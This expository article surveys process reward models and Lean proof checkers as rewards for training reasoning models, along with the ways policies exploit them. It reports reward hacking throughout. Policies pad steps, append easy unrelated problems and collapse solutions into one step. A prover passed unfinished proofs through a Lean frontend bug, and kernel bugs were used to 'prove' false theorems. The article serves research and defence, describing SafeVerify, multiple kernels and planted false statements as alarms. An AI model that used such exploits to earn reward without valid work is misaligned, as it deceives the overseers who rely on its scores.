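Such a label estimates how useful the step is to the model that continues from it, not whether the step is valid. In the face-mask problem from DeepMind's 2022 study, a model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and still got the right answer, twelve. If most continuations from that sentence also reached twelve, the sentence would get a high label. A valid step in a very hard problem can get a label of 0 because the model never solves the problem from there.

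Lean can't measure how useful a step is. If a model tried to finish the proof of "2 = 3 or 2 = 2" from each possible first step, every continuation from `left` would fail and most from `right` would succeed. The label is an estimate of the chance of success, which Kim and Yun named as the ideal potential for a theorem prover.

The third way is to have another model judge each step. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2026) used an open model with 32 billion parameters to check eight solutions to each of 8,000 problems. The model checked each solution 16 times, and they kept the majority verdict on each step. They then labelled 788 steps themselves without looking at the model's labels. The majority verdicts matched theirs on 89% of steps, compared with 76% for a single check. Voting removes occasional mistakes but not those the judge makes nearly every time.

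The team also tried showing the judge the correct final answer. This produced slightly worse training data than voting without the answer, because the judge tended to accept flawed steps in solutions that reached the correct answer and reject sound steps in solutions that didn't.

Early PRMs gave each step a number. Many newer ones write an explanation and then a verdict, and some also use the steps that come after the one being judged. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach. In its analysis, a version without the later steps marked the wrong place as the first error in 37.6% of cases, and adding them reduced this to 15.7%. Much of the improvement came from solutions in which the model tries an odd idea that later turns out to be necessary. However, during a search the later steps don't exist yet, so a model has to write them before the PRM can judge the current one.

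### How often they find the first mistake

ProcessBench is the usual test. It has 3,400 solutions, from grade-school to olympiad level, and the judge has to name the first wrong step or state that there is none. The score combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on correct ones:

score = 2 × (accuracy on flawed) × (accuracy on correct) / (sum of the two)

A judge that accepts every solution scores 0%, while one that accepts every correct solution and finds the first error in half of the flawed ones scores 67%.

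Hard2Verify applies the same task to 200 solutions that three leading models from 2025 wrote for recent competition problems, most of which require a proof.

| Judge | ProcessBench | Hard2Verify |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd, 7B (continuation labels) | 31.5 | – |
| Skywork-PRM, 7B | 42.1 | 8.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math PRM, 7B (OpenAI's human labels) | 56.5 | – |
| ScalePRM, 14B (repeated model judgements) | 67.5 | – |
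| GPRM, 14B (model-written analyses) | 75.8 | – |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 72B | 78.3 | 37.3 |
| o1-mini, a general model | 87.9 | – |
| GPT-5, a general model | – | 69.7 |

The table doesn't show which labels are best, because the PRMs started from different models. Two papers offer closer comparisons. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) found that a different automatic signal beat continuation labels on every part of ProcessBench. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) concluded that real step annotations are still particularly important for locating errors, after a PRM trained on automatic pseudo-labels scored very low.

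The best PRM in the table lost more than half its score on the harder test. Pandit and colleagues found that weaker judges fail there because they mark nearly every step as correct. Kong and colleagues found a similar bias in general-purpose models from 2026, which they tested on 888 proofs at undergraduate and doctoral-exam level, chosen partly because they were hard for another model to judge. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96% of the valid proofs but rejected only 38% of the invalid ones. GPT-5.5 was more balanced, at 79% and 73%. When a judge also had to locate and explain the error correctly, the best combined score was 65.1. Newer models may well do better.

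Checking a solution repeatedly catches many more wrong steps. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) ran a small general model eight times on each Hard2Verify solution and counted a step as wrong if any run flagged it. This caught about 90% of the wrong steps, but every extra run can add false alarms.

Their own method borrows an idea from Lean. A model rewrites the proof as separate blocks, each with its premises and conclusion stated, and checks them one at a time. On Hard2Verify, this caught about as many errors as checking the whole solution at once, with fewer false alarms. It also caught more of the known mistakes in a set of research papers.

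A learned judge can also give different verdicts on the same proof. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) found in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* that smaller open models were at most about 10% less accurate than leading ones, but up to about 25% less consistent when judging the same proof again. Lean gives the same proof the same verdict every time, unless the check hits a time limit.

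### Training a policy to please a PRM

A PRM's accuracy on these fixed tests can be a poor guide to how it will perform as a reward. Reinforcement learning produces solutions that get a high score from a particular PRM, and the tests contain no solutions written to do this.

DeepSeek had already given up on PRMs for this purpose by January 2025, when its report on the reasoning model R1 listed them among its unsuccessful attempts. DeepSeek argued that it is hard to define a step in general reasoning and hard to tell whether a step is correct, since automatic labels were unsatisfactory and human labels were too slow to scale. It also warned that a policy would learn to exploit a PRM, and that retraining the PRM to keep up would require more computation and complicate training.

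Rahman and colleagues later trained a 7-billion-parameter model with several rewards based on their PRM, and the model exploited three of them in different ways.

In the first case, the reward was the PRM's final score for the whole solution. The policy attempted the assigned problem, then added an unrelated one it could already solve. The PRM graded the added problem and gave full marks. The average reward reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 training updates, while accuracy on the test problems fell to nearly zero. Training became stable once solutions could earn a reward only if they had exactly one marked answer and no text after it.

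The second reward paid for the proportion of steps that the PRM marked correct:

reward = 0.4 × (steps marked correct / all steps) + 0.6 × final verdict

A failed solution with four good steps and one bad one scores 0.4 × 4/5 = 0.32. If the policy splits the same good work into 38 tiny steps, the solution scores 0.4 × 38/39 = 0.39. The policy learned to do this. On one problem, it used 19 steps after 80 updates and 39 after 270, spreading simple additions over several lines. The PRM also missed more errors in the longer solutions.

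The third reward gave each step either +1 or −1, divided by the number of steps in the solution. Each correct step in a ten-step solution earned 0.1, but a correct step earned 1 if it was the only step, so the policy put its entire solution into one step.

An exact checker would have prevented only the first of these outright. A Lean file states which theorem it proves, so a proof of something else doesn't count. The other two exploited how the reward added up the step scores, which can be a problem even when the scores are perfectly accurate, as in the earlier example of a prover rewarded for writing `skip`.

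Rahman and colleagues got their best result from step scores by using them to correct the usual outcome training. They withheld the penalty from sound steps in failed solutions and the credit from bad steps in successful ones. Accuracy averaged 44.0% on three benchmarks, compared with 41.1% when every step shared the final verdict. Without a step penalty, this scheme also led the model to split its solutions into more and more steps. Unlike Kim and Yun's Lean reward, however, it does not make valid steps in a failed proof less likely.

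### Using the PRM only when the answer check is silent

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) measured the damage from replacing the answer check with a PRM. The reward was the product of the PRM's step scores, which OpenAI had used to rank solutions. The table shows the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model after training.

| Reward | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 39.8% | 71.1% | 15.1% |
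| Product of PRM scores | 14.2% | 31.2% | 3.6% |
| Product of PRM scores, gated | 39.6% | 71.0% | 25.3% |
| PRM scores for each step | 34.0% | 67.7% | 7.2% |
| PRM scores for each step, gated (VeriGate) | 41.6% | 72.1% | 27.7% |

The gate is a rule for when to use the PRM. If some of the eight attempts at a problem are right and some are wrong, training uses only the answer check. If all eight are wrong, the answer check can't distinguish them, so training uses the PRM instead. Before training, the small model failed every attempt on 45.6% of the training problems.

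The gate recovered nearly all the lost accuracy, and it is easy to add wherever the result can be checked exactly. A 7-billion-parameter model lost little accuracy even without the gate, scoring 61.0% on MATH-500 with the PRM reward and 61.7% with the answer check. The paper doesn't establish why, but training adjusted only a small set of added parameters in this larger model, which may have limited how much it could change.

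VeriGate also changes how the PRM's scores enter training. Each step gets the sum of its own score and all later ones, and the algorithm compares this sum with the average for the whole group of attempts:

advantage = (sum from this step on − group average) / group standard deviation

Agrawal and colleagues prove that if the policy finds a phrase that raises every sum in the group by the same amount, the increase cancels and training doesn't reinforce the phrase. This prevents one kind of reward hacking, but training can still reinforce a trick that appears in only one attempt out of eight. When scores are positive, the sum also grows with the number of steps remaining, so it may favour long solutions.

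The paper's best-known plot shows the PRM's score rising quickly during training while correctness stays nearly flat. The plot is limited evidence because it covers only problems chosen for their difficulty, on which every method's accuracy stayed close to zero. Scoring solutions with a second PRM, Math-Shepherd, gives stronger evidence. After training on the product reward, the policy's solutions averaged 0.51 from the PRM used in training and 0.03 from Math-Shepherd. VeriGate's solutions averaged 0.20 and 0.14, respectively. Both sets of solutions had about as many correct answers, so the first policy had apparently learned what its training PRM scores highly. Its wrong but high-scoring solutions were longer and had more steps than its other wrong ones.

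Even a PRM that a policy can exploit may be better than no signal. The team trained the small model only on problems it had failed every time, so the answer check gave it almost nothing to learn from. The model scored 20.0% on MATH-500 when trained with the answer check and 36.4% when trained with the product of PRM scores.

### Seven faulty judges and an exact one

In most of these experiments, nobody knows the true quality of each piece of reasoning, so the damage from a bad judge shows up only in final answers. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task in which a program can compute that quality. Its experiment is the closest so far to a controlled comparison of exact and imperfect feedback on reasoning, although the task involves access policies instead of proofs.

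An access policy here is an ordered list of rules that determines whether an AI agent may take an action such as sending an email. The decision depends on ten features of the request, including the user's role, the destination and whether the message contains passwords. These features have 124,416 possible combinations. The model receives a request, the policy and the decision, and explains the decision in two to four sentences.

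For each request, the program tries every combination and finds the smallest sets of features that determine the decision whatever the other features are. It can then score an explanation exactly. Precision is the share of cited features that belong to at least one of these sets. Recall is the largest share of any one set that the explanation covers. The score combines the two as ProcessBench combines its two accuracies, with deductions for excessive length or stating the wrong decision. If an explanation cites eight features and only three matter, its precision is 3/8, and with full recall it scores 0.55.

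The team then built seven faulty versions of this scorer and used each one to train a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 updates. They also scored every explanation with the exact scorer, but used those scores for training only in the control runs. The model's true score started at 0.731. Paired results in the table come from runs with different random seeds. "Wrong rankings" is how often the scorer ranks the worse of two explanations higher. The team measured this on prepared examples, without training a model.

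| Scorer | Its fault | Wrong rankings | True score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0% | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Outcome-only | Checks only the stated decision | 45% | 0.714 |
| Sufficiency | Ignores irrelevant features if the cited ones settle the decision | 21% | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall-only | Measures recall but not precision | 19% | 0.692 |
| Noise, 5% | Misreads each feature with 5% probability | 8% | 0.821 |
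| Noise, 15% | The same, with 15% probability | 19% | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Noise, 30% | The same, with 30% probability | 35% | 0.641 |
| Coarse | Can't distinguish some related features | 4% | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Stale | Uses a policy with one rule missing | 7% | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language model | Claude Haiku reads which features the text cites | 9% | 0.865 |

The sufficiency and recall-only scorers don't penalize extra features, so the model learned to cite nearly everything. In one sufficiency run, the average number of features cited rose from 5.1 to 8.6. The sufficiency scorer gave the trained model 0.940, but its true score was 0.667. The explanations didn't get longer, so monitoring only their length would have missed the extra citations.

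Outcome-only training failed in another way. Every explanation stated the right decision, so all got full marks, and 137 of the 150 updates provided no training signal. The true score ended close to where it started.

Arunkumar and colleagues call a scorer optimistic if it rates explanations too high on average and pessimistic if it rates them too low. They found that the damage in their main runs roughly followed a formula:

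loss in true score ≈ b × (share of wrong rankings) × (share of updates with a signal)

The factor b was 1.81 for optimistic scorers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. For the first sufficiency run, this gives a loss of 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547 = 0.21, and the measured loss was 0.20. The proposed explanation is that an optimistic scorer rewards a bad habit that the model can learn, while a pessimistic one mostly discards good work.

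However, the formula describes harm per wrong ranking. Random noise is pessimistic here, but at 15% noise the model still ended below its starting point, about as low as under the sufficiency scorer.

When the team repeated the experiment with different software and a second model family, the sufficiency scorer did harm in all ten new runs, clearly in seven, but the loss was between 0.02 and 0.10 instead of about 0.22. Several further tests did not explain the difference. Optimistic scorers again did more harm per wrong ranking, though with a wide margin of error. The direction of the effect therefore looks fairly solid, but its size is unknown.

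On hard proofs, learned judges mostly make optimistic errors, accepting bad work. Lean's ordinary errors are pessimistic, such as rejecting a valid proof that takes too long to check. If optimistic errors also do more harm than pessimistic ones in mathematics, PRMs are at a disadvantage.

In the same experiment, the run with Claude Haiku as a learned judge did about as well as the exact controls, which averaged 0.871. But this was a single run, and Haiku only had to identify which features an explanation cited, while a program did the rest. That is much easier than deciding whether a proof step follows.

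Exact scoring did not guarantee a good result either. One exact-reward run collapsed to 0.401 under an earlier training recipe that did not limit the size of each update. On five real access policies not used in training, the model that had learned to pad got the highest average from an exact scorer, 0.779, because citing nearly everything happens to score well on those policies. The differences between models were within the margin of error, but the ranking shows that an exact scorer can still reward padding.

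### What a learned judge can do that Lean can't

Rahman and colleagues also found that, once they had added the format rules, training on their PRM's verdicts worked better than training on the true final answers. It led to higher scores on all six mathematics benchmarks, with an average of 47.4% against 43.9%. Random rewards produced no improvement, so not just any reward would have helped this model.

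A likely reason is that checking only the final answer gives full marks to lucky guesses, while a model that evaluates the whole solution can reject them. But the comparison used a single verdict per solution as the reward, so it doesn't show that step-level rewards work better. Most of the gain appeared only when the PRM generated written reasons before each step's verdict; without them, the average was 44.1%. The PRM was also twice the size of the policy and was trained on a still larger model's judgements, so its rewards may have carried information that an answer key doesn't contain.

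DeepSeek returned to learned judges in November 2025, this time for whole proofs. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier on proofs that experts had graded. The verifier lists the problems it finds in a proof, then scores the proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or missing details, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw.

At first the verifier was rewarded only for matching the experts' scores, so it could give a bad proof the right score while listing faults that didn't exist. The team trained a second model, a meta-verifier, to check whether the listed faults exist and justify the score, and made its rating part of the verifier's reward. The average rating of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. The meta-verifier gave these ratings, so they aren't an independent measure of the improvement.

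The team then used the verifier to train a prover, which has to write a proof and grade it:

reward = 0.76 × (verifier's score for the proof) + 0.24 × (quality of the self-assessment)

The second part of the reward depends on how closely the prover's own grade matches the verifier's and on whether its stated reasons are sound. A prover can earn 0.24 for submitting a worthless proof and grading it as worthless, but it earns nothing if it grades the same proof as perfect. Lean gives no credit for admitting failure. A wrong proof can also earn the full reward if the verifier mistakenly accepts it, whereas Lean would reject it.

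The team retrained the verifier on new proofs that were hard to judge, to keep it ahead of the prover. They ran many checks on each proof and used the meta-verifier to confirm any faults those checks found. In the last two rounds, this process completely replaced human graders.

Human experts marked the competition results. The system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. On the 2024 Putnam competition it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. For the hardest problems, it started with 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. Every problem it fully solved had a proof that passed all 64 checks. Shao and colleagues note that Seed-Prover, which writes its proofs in Lean, also solved five of the six olympiad problems. At that level, a learned judge with enough repeated checking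 produced a prover about as strong as one trained with an exact checker.

A learned judge can also penalise faults that Lean accepts. DeepSeek's grading rules deduct half the marks for omitted details and require steps to be clearly demonstrated, and GPRM checks whether each step is still relevant to the original problem. A judge with rules like these could mark down a proof that establishes p = 2 three times, or one by AlphaProof that includes a separate case in which no real numbers exist. It could also penalise false claims in the plan that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 writes before its Lean code.

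## Can a prover earn reward without a valid proof?

One of DeepSeek's provers earned reward without a valid proof in 2025, because of a bug in the part of Lean that reports errors. In 2026, people working with AI found several soundness bugs in Lean's kernel, any of which could make it accept a false theorem. None of the reports on these bugs describes a prover exploiting one during training.

### DeepSeek's unfinished proofs

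DeepSeek announced DeepSeek-Prover-V2 on 30 April 2025. The next day, Wang Jingting pointed out in the *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* thread on Lean's Zulip chat that two Putnam proofs in the paper's appendix seemed to prove nothing of substance. Both relied on a search tactic that people use while still writing a proof. It looks for theorems that might apply. If none finishes the goal, it lists suggestions and fills the gap with `sorry`, the placeholder for a missing proof. Other users soon found a third case among DeepSeek's released miniF2F solutions.

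Lean normally warns about `sorry`. DeepSeek was using Lean 4.9.0, which was about ten months old and had a bug in its frontend, the layer above the kernel that runs tactics and reports problems. Rute (2025) explains in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List* that when the search tactic appeared together with another unusual feature, Lean didn't report the `sorry`, didn't store the theorem and never sent the proof to the kernel. The bug could also hide ordinary errors, and one of the Putnam proofs contained a failed rewriting step that Lean hadn't reported. Huajian Xin, who had worked on the previous version of the prover, said that its checking program relied on Lean's warning messages and counted a proof as correct if Lean reported no problems, and that the new version probably did the same.

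The proofs never reached the kernel, so the kernel was not at fault. When Rute first called the problem a soundness bug, the mathematician Patrick Massot objected that the term refers only to the kernel. He thought the main fault was in DeepSeek's pipeline, which never checked that the kernel had accepted anything. Rute dropped the term but replied that nearly all Lean users rely on the same messages.

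The bug changed few results. Users rechecked all 439 released miniF2F solutions and found one false proof in the validation set, so the 88.9% score on the test set stood. DeepSeek later removed the file and lowered its score in one validation category from 18 out of 18 to 17. The bug didn't affect the large model's Putnam score, but it mattered most for the 13 extra Putnam problems that DeepSeek had credited to its 7-billion-parameter model. In a revised paper that summer, DeepSeek acknowledged that the small model had used the bug to pass several Putnam problems.

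In those 13 problems, the small model triggered the bug with a technique for handling the sizes of finite sets. DeepSeek had at first presented this technique as a skill the model had discovered through reinforcement learning. When the models wrote proofs without planning first, the small one solved 23 Putnam problems, while the large one, with almost a hundred times as many parameters, solved only 16. *LeanTree* (2025) suggests that the small model may have learned to exploit the search tactic while the large one had not.

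Nobody outside DeepSeek has seen the training records, so we can only guess at the reason. A weaker prover faces more problems where only a false proof can earn it a reward, and the training algorithm gives more weight to rare successes. If Lean accepts one proof in a group of 32, that proof gets an advantage of about +5.6, compared with +2.6 for each when Lean accepts four. The algorithm therefore reinforces a false proof most strongly when the model can't otherwise solve the problem.

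The large model may also have used the bug once. The validation category that lost a point appeared in a table of its results, but this is weak evidence because the table also counted problems that a 7-billion-parameter prover had solved earlier in the project.

A model that has already learned the habit can keep it after Lean is repaired. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) tested the released 7-billion-parameter model under Lean 4.9.0 more than a year later and prints one of the suspect proofs it found. The proof tries a series of genuine solvers, then uses the search tactic if they all fail. Scanning the text for `sorry` missed the gap, but listing the proof's axioms revealed it.

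### Which checks would have caught the false proofs?

Rute went through each of the standard checks. Rechecking stored proofs with the kernel is usually the most trusted check, but it would have missed these proofs because Lean had never stored the theorems, so the kernel would have had nothing to recheck.

| Check | Would it have caught the false proofs? |
|---|---|
| Compile the file and look for errors | No, Lean reported none |
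| Ask Lean which axioms the theorem uses | Yes, Lean would have replied that no such theorem existed |
| Recheck all stored proofs with the kernel | No, the false theorems were not among them |
| Compare the stored theorems with a list of the required ones | Yes, the theorem would have been missing |

The command that lists axioms can fail too. While investigating the DeepSeek case, Thomas Zhu found a separate frontend bug in Lean 4.19.0 that made the command report no axioms for a theorem with a `sorry` in it. Lean still printed an error, so someone who checked both the errors and the axioms would have noticed the problem.

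Checking tools now combine these tests. SafeVerify, by the Zulip user GasStationManager, rechecks the stored proofs with the kernel, rejects any axiom beyond the standard three and compares each theorem with a trusted copy of its statement. The comparison also catches files that change the meaning of a theorem's symbols. When one user redefined the square-root sign so that Lean accepted a false equation, SafeVerify rejected the file because the theorem no longer matched the original. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes comparator, a similar tool from the Lean community, and recommends using the strictest available checks in the training reward. A team that applies them only to its final results may discover the problem after using the computation for training.

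A newer version of Lean would also have prevented the false proofs. According to the Zulip thread, the bug affected versions up to 4.12.0, though *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* dates the fix to 4.20.0. But a newer version can reject proofs from a prover trained on an old one. When one user ran DeepSeek's miniF2F solutions under Lean 4.19.0, 73 of them failed, mostly because library theorems had been renamed.

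Other teams had to recheck their comparisons. *Prover Agent* (2025) took its DeepSeek figures from the revised paper and reran the smaller Goedel-Prover-V2 model to get a baseline without such bugs.

### Proofs that trust compiled code

Some proofs are allowed to skip part of the kernel's checking. For example, the tactic `native_decide` proves a statement by compiling and running a program that computes the answer, then accepting the output through an extra axiom. This is much faster than having the kernel do a long calculation.

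*A more robust RL pipeline?* (GasStationManager, 2025) reports that 11 of Kimina-Prover's published miniF2F solutions use this tactic. All the others passed SafeVerify. The 11 aren't known to be wrong, and the example GasStationManager examined only counted the members of a small set. Whether these 11 problems should count as solved depends on what a benchmark allows. A team that permits the tactic during training must trust the compiler as well as the much smaller kernel.

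While testing a code-review method with GPT-5.6, the security company Trail of Bits found a text-handling function whose compiled version gave a different answer from its definition in Lean. The two answers contradict each other, and Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) uses that contradiction to "prove" the theorem in a few lines. The editor shows the usual check marks. The kernel was not at fault, and the list of axioms shows that the proof relies on compiled code. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory-safety part of the problem about three hours after the report and corrected the remaining mismatch within five days.

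### Bugs in the kernel

A kernel bug is more serious because every other check depends on the kernel being correct. Lean's kernel had several such bugs in the summer of 2026.

Patrick Hulin found a bug in Lean with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean's release notes (2026) describe the 22 July fix. Exploiting the bug required a proof file containing a hostile program that ran in the same process as the kernel. Such a program already had cruder ways to make Lean accept a bad proof. The bug didn't affect comparator.

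Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture that he had produced with AI help. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Kumar's file contained no `sorry`, and Lean's official kernel accepted it. So did a week-old copy of nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language, Rust.

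The disproof was invalid. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "false" and reported the bug, and Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the kernel skipped a type check when handling nested inductive types, which are data types defined partly in terms of lists or other containers of themselves. Lean's frontend does make that check, so the faulty definition could reach the kernel only through metaprogramming, meaning code in the file that runs during checking and hands definitions straight to the kernel. In the DeepSeek case, by contrast, the frontend failed and the kernel would have rejected the proof.

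Nanoda made the check that Lean was missing but had an unrelated bug, which Bailey's project had fixed a week before anyone reported the one in Lean. The disproof was built to exploit both bugs. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the report on nanoda. Lean's release notes (2026) for the repaired version warn that the bug could be exploited even when using comparator, and advise anyone who checks untrusted proofs to update nanoda as well.

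The Lean developers then searched for more mistakes with help from Daniel Selsam of OpenAI and an AI model specialised in cybersecurity, which found further programming mistakes in the kernel. They had fixed all of these by 1 August, and de Moura published a second postmortem on 24 August about the search. The mistakes in the first batch could again be reached only through metaprogramming, and nanoda caught all of them. People working with Claude also found seven bugs in Rocq, another proof checker, in 2026.

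A prover that writes whole Lean files might be able to use bugs of this kind if it can include its own metaprograms, but one that can only choose tactics from a restricted list couldn't easily do so. Some people suggested removing metaprogramming from Lean for this reason. De Moura rejects the idea because an attacker can also write Lean's compiled proof files directly, without going through the frontend. The kernel therefore has to reject bad definitions wherever they come from.

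### Extra kernels, and kernels with a proof of consistency

By October 2026, rechecking a project with several kernels took one command. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) introduces `lake check`, which exports a project's proofs and runs the official kernel on them in a sandbox, separate from the rest of Lean. A stricter setting adds four other kernels and a version of the official kernel that stops if its memory becomes corrupted, whereas the ordinary version might return a wrong answer.

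One of the new kernels, con-leche, comes with a proof of its own consistency. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under close supervision by Joachim Breitner of the Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops Lean. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, meaning that the accepted definitions and theorems can be interpreted as true statements about sets. A proof of "false" has no such interpretation, so con-leche can't accept one unless set theory itself is inconsistent or the software that runs con-leche has a bug.

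The argument is slightly circular because Lean's official kernel checked this consistency proof. A kernel bug could in principle have let a faulty proof through, but only through an unlucky accident or a deliberate exploit. People can also read the idea behind the proof without relying on the kernel.

The compiler is a more practical worry, because con-leche is written in Lean and depends on Lean's compiler and large-number code. Breitner therefore had AI translate the kernel into Rust and proved that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. The Rust version, con-ron, uses a different compiler, so the same compiler error is unlikely to affect both.

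Con-leche's extra safety doesn't slow it down. It executes 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel on Mathlib, and with eight threads it checks the whole library in about 100 seconds. But de Moura says the current way of exporting proofs to outside kernels doesn't scale to projects as large as Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which has more than 13 million lines of Lean, or another recent project with more than 50 million.

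### Are independent checkers worth their cost?

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, doubts that checking proofs with a second, independent kernel is worthwhile. An independent kernel needs a stored copy of the complete proof object, which takes a lot of memory. Two days after the Collatz bug became public, Paulson (2026) wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. Nanoda, an independent checker, had just failed to catch one. Paulson objected that stored proofs are a constant burden, kept for the sake of a backup that can fail too.

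Paulson favors a smaller kernel. Isabelle and its relatives use programming-language protections to ensure that only a few basic rules can create a theorem, so they don't need to store proofs. They also build inductive types and recursive functions out of simpler logic, outside the kernel. This takes a lot of work, but a mistake there can't produce a contradiction. Lean builds inductive types into its kernel, which is where the Collatz bug was. Paulson adds that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, and HOL Light and HOL4, two related systems, have had fewer.

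De Moura draws the opposite lesson from the same event. Fooling both kernels took two distinct bugs, and an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected the disproof. His postmortem also contains something close to the example Paulson lacked, since nanoda caught every other kernel bug found in the search with OpenAI's model. But those were bugs people had searched for, not errors in a proof anyone had believed.

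De Moura has the stronger argument about independent kernels, at least for AI provers. If training rewards only proofs that two kernels accept, an attempt that exploits a bug in just one earns nothing. Training therefore can't reinforce each exploit separately, and the model would have to exploit both bugs in the same attempt. This protection is much weaker against someone who already knows both bugs, as the Collatz file demonstrated, and it disappears if the two kernels share code. Lean4lean, another kernel, also had the Collatz bug because its treatment of inductive types was ported from the official kernel.

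Paulson's case for a small kernel still holds. The Lean developers seem to accept part of it, since Arthur Adjedj is now working on simpler kernels whose rules would be easier to check by hand.

### How a checker's bugs differ from a PRM's errors

A bug in a proof checker is a specific mistake in code, so once someone finds it, a programmer can fix it, add a test to keep it from returning, and recheck every old proof. GasStationManager rechecked nearly all of DeepSeek's miniF2F solutions overnight, leaving little doubt about which ones were valid.

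When a PRM accepts a false step, there is no single line of code to correct, because its scores depend on billions of parameters. Its errors are spread across the range of possible solutions. Retraining it on known mistakes may fix those and similar ones, but it can introduce others, and nobody can list the ones that remain. The retrained PRM can also be wrong when it is used to recheck old solutions. Policies routinely learn to exploit PRMs, often within a few hundred training updates, whereas the known exploits of Lean depended on rare combinations of features.

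However, a checker bug can do more damage than a PRM's mistake once a model has found it. A PRM's mistake usually raises the score of only certain kinds of solution. Any theorem can be proved from "false", so a prover that could prove "false" at will would get full reward on every problem. For this reason, Rute was surprised that DeepSeek's model hadn't used the search tactic far more often. Another user guessed that training had stopped before the model learned to use it routinely.

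GasStationManager's main worry is that training rewards a model for breaking the checker without alerting anyone. The score rises just as it would if the prover had become better at mathematics. Developers who train against a PRM expect it to make mistakes, so they often track an independent measure, such as final answers. A team that trusts Lean completely may not track one. DeepSeek's own paper presented two false proofs as examples of a new skill.

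### Planting false statements as alarms

GasStationManager proposed detecting checker faults by mixing statements known to be false into the training problems. If the checker accepts a proof of one, it is faulty, and the developers can stop the run and find out why. A variant uses a statement and its negation. Because they can't both be true, accepted proofs of both reveal a fault even if nobody knows which statement is false.

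With a sound checker, the planted statements would only waste some computation. The developers would have to keep any accepted proof of a planted statement out of the training data, or the prover would learn the exploit from it. AlphaProof and the first DeepSeek-Prover already attempt negations, but both drop a statement once they have disproved it. They would need to keep trying to prove some of the disproved statements for a contradiction to show up.

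The alarm works only if the model uses its exploit on a planted statement. If it does so in a share q of its attempts, the chance of at least one alarm in n attempts is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If an exploit appears once in a thousand attempts, 1,000 attempts give a 63% chance of detecting it, and 3,000 give 95%. But an exploit may appear only with certain kinds of problem, as DeepSeek's did with problems about the sizes of sets, and planted statements about other subjects would miss it. Rute also warned that a language model may not seriously try to prove something blatantly false, so the planted statements have to look plausible.

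GasStationManager also worried that if developers discard the versions of a model that set off an alarm and continue training, the remaining versions may exploit the checker only where there is no trap. That danger seems greatest while the bug remains. Once developers fix it, the exploit earns no reward on any statement, and they can restart from a version saved before the exploit appeared.

Rute thought better checking would make most of this unnecessary, because a small, heavily inspected kernel has few places for bugs. The kernel bugs of 2026 weaken that argument, but the verified kernels that followed strengthen it again.

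A second kind of alarm is a language model that reads accepted proofs without access to Lean. GasStationManager gave DeepSeek's false miniF2F proof to two models from 2025, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and both identified the line with the search tactic as a gap. Zhu then noticed that o3 had also listed nonexistent errors and that Opus 4 had missed some real ones. Both models also rejected a valid proof that was hard to follow. Current models would probably do better, but such a reader is still more useful for choosing which proofs a person should inspect than for deciding rewards, because a prover could exploit its mistakes.

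## Does the checked theorem say what was meant?

Even a checker without bugs gives full reward for a valid proof of the wrong statement. Lean checks a proof against the formal statement, which a person or model may have mistranslated from the original.

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard's Lean version looks right, but it covers all natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. The statement is false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean still accepts it as well-formed.

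Someone would probably notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the theorem. A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. Suppose someone tried to repair Buzzard's version by adding the assumption 0 < a, but typed a < 0. No natural number is less than 0, so the theorem would apply to no numbers, and a prover could prove it in one line. The kernel would accept the proof, which would need no `sorry` and no unusual axioms, but it would not be a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

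### Four questions about a Lean proof

Buzzard suggests asking four questions when someone claims that Lean has checked a theorem, particularly if AI wrote the code:

1. Does the Lean statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does it exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

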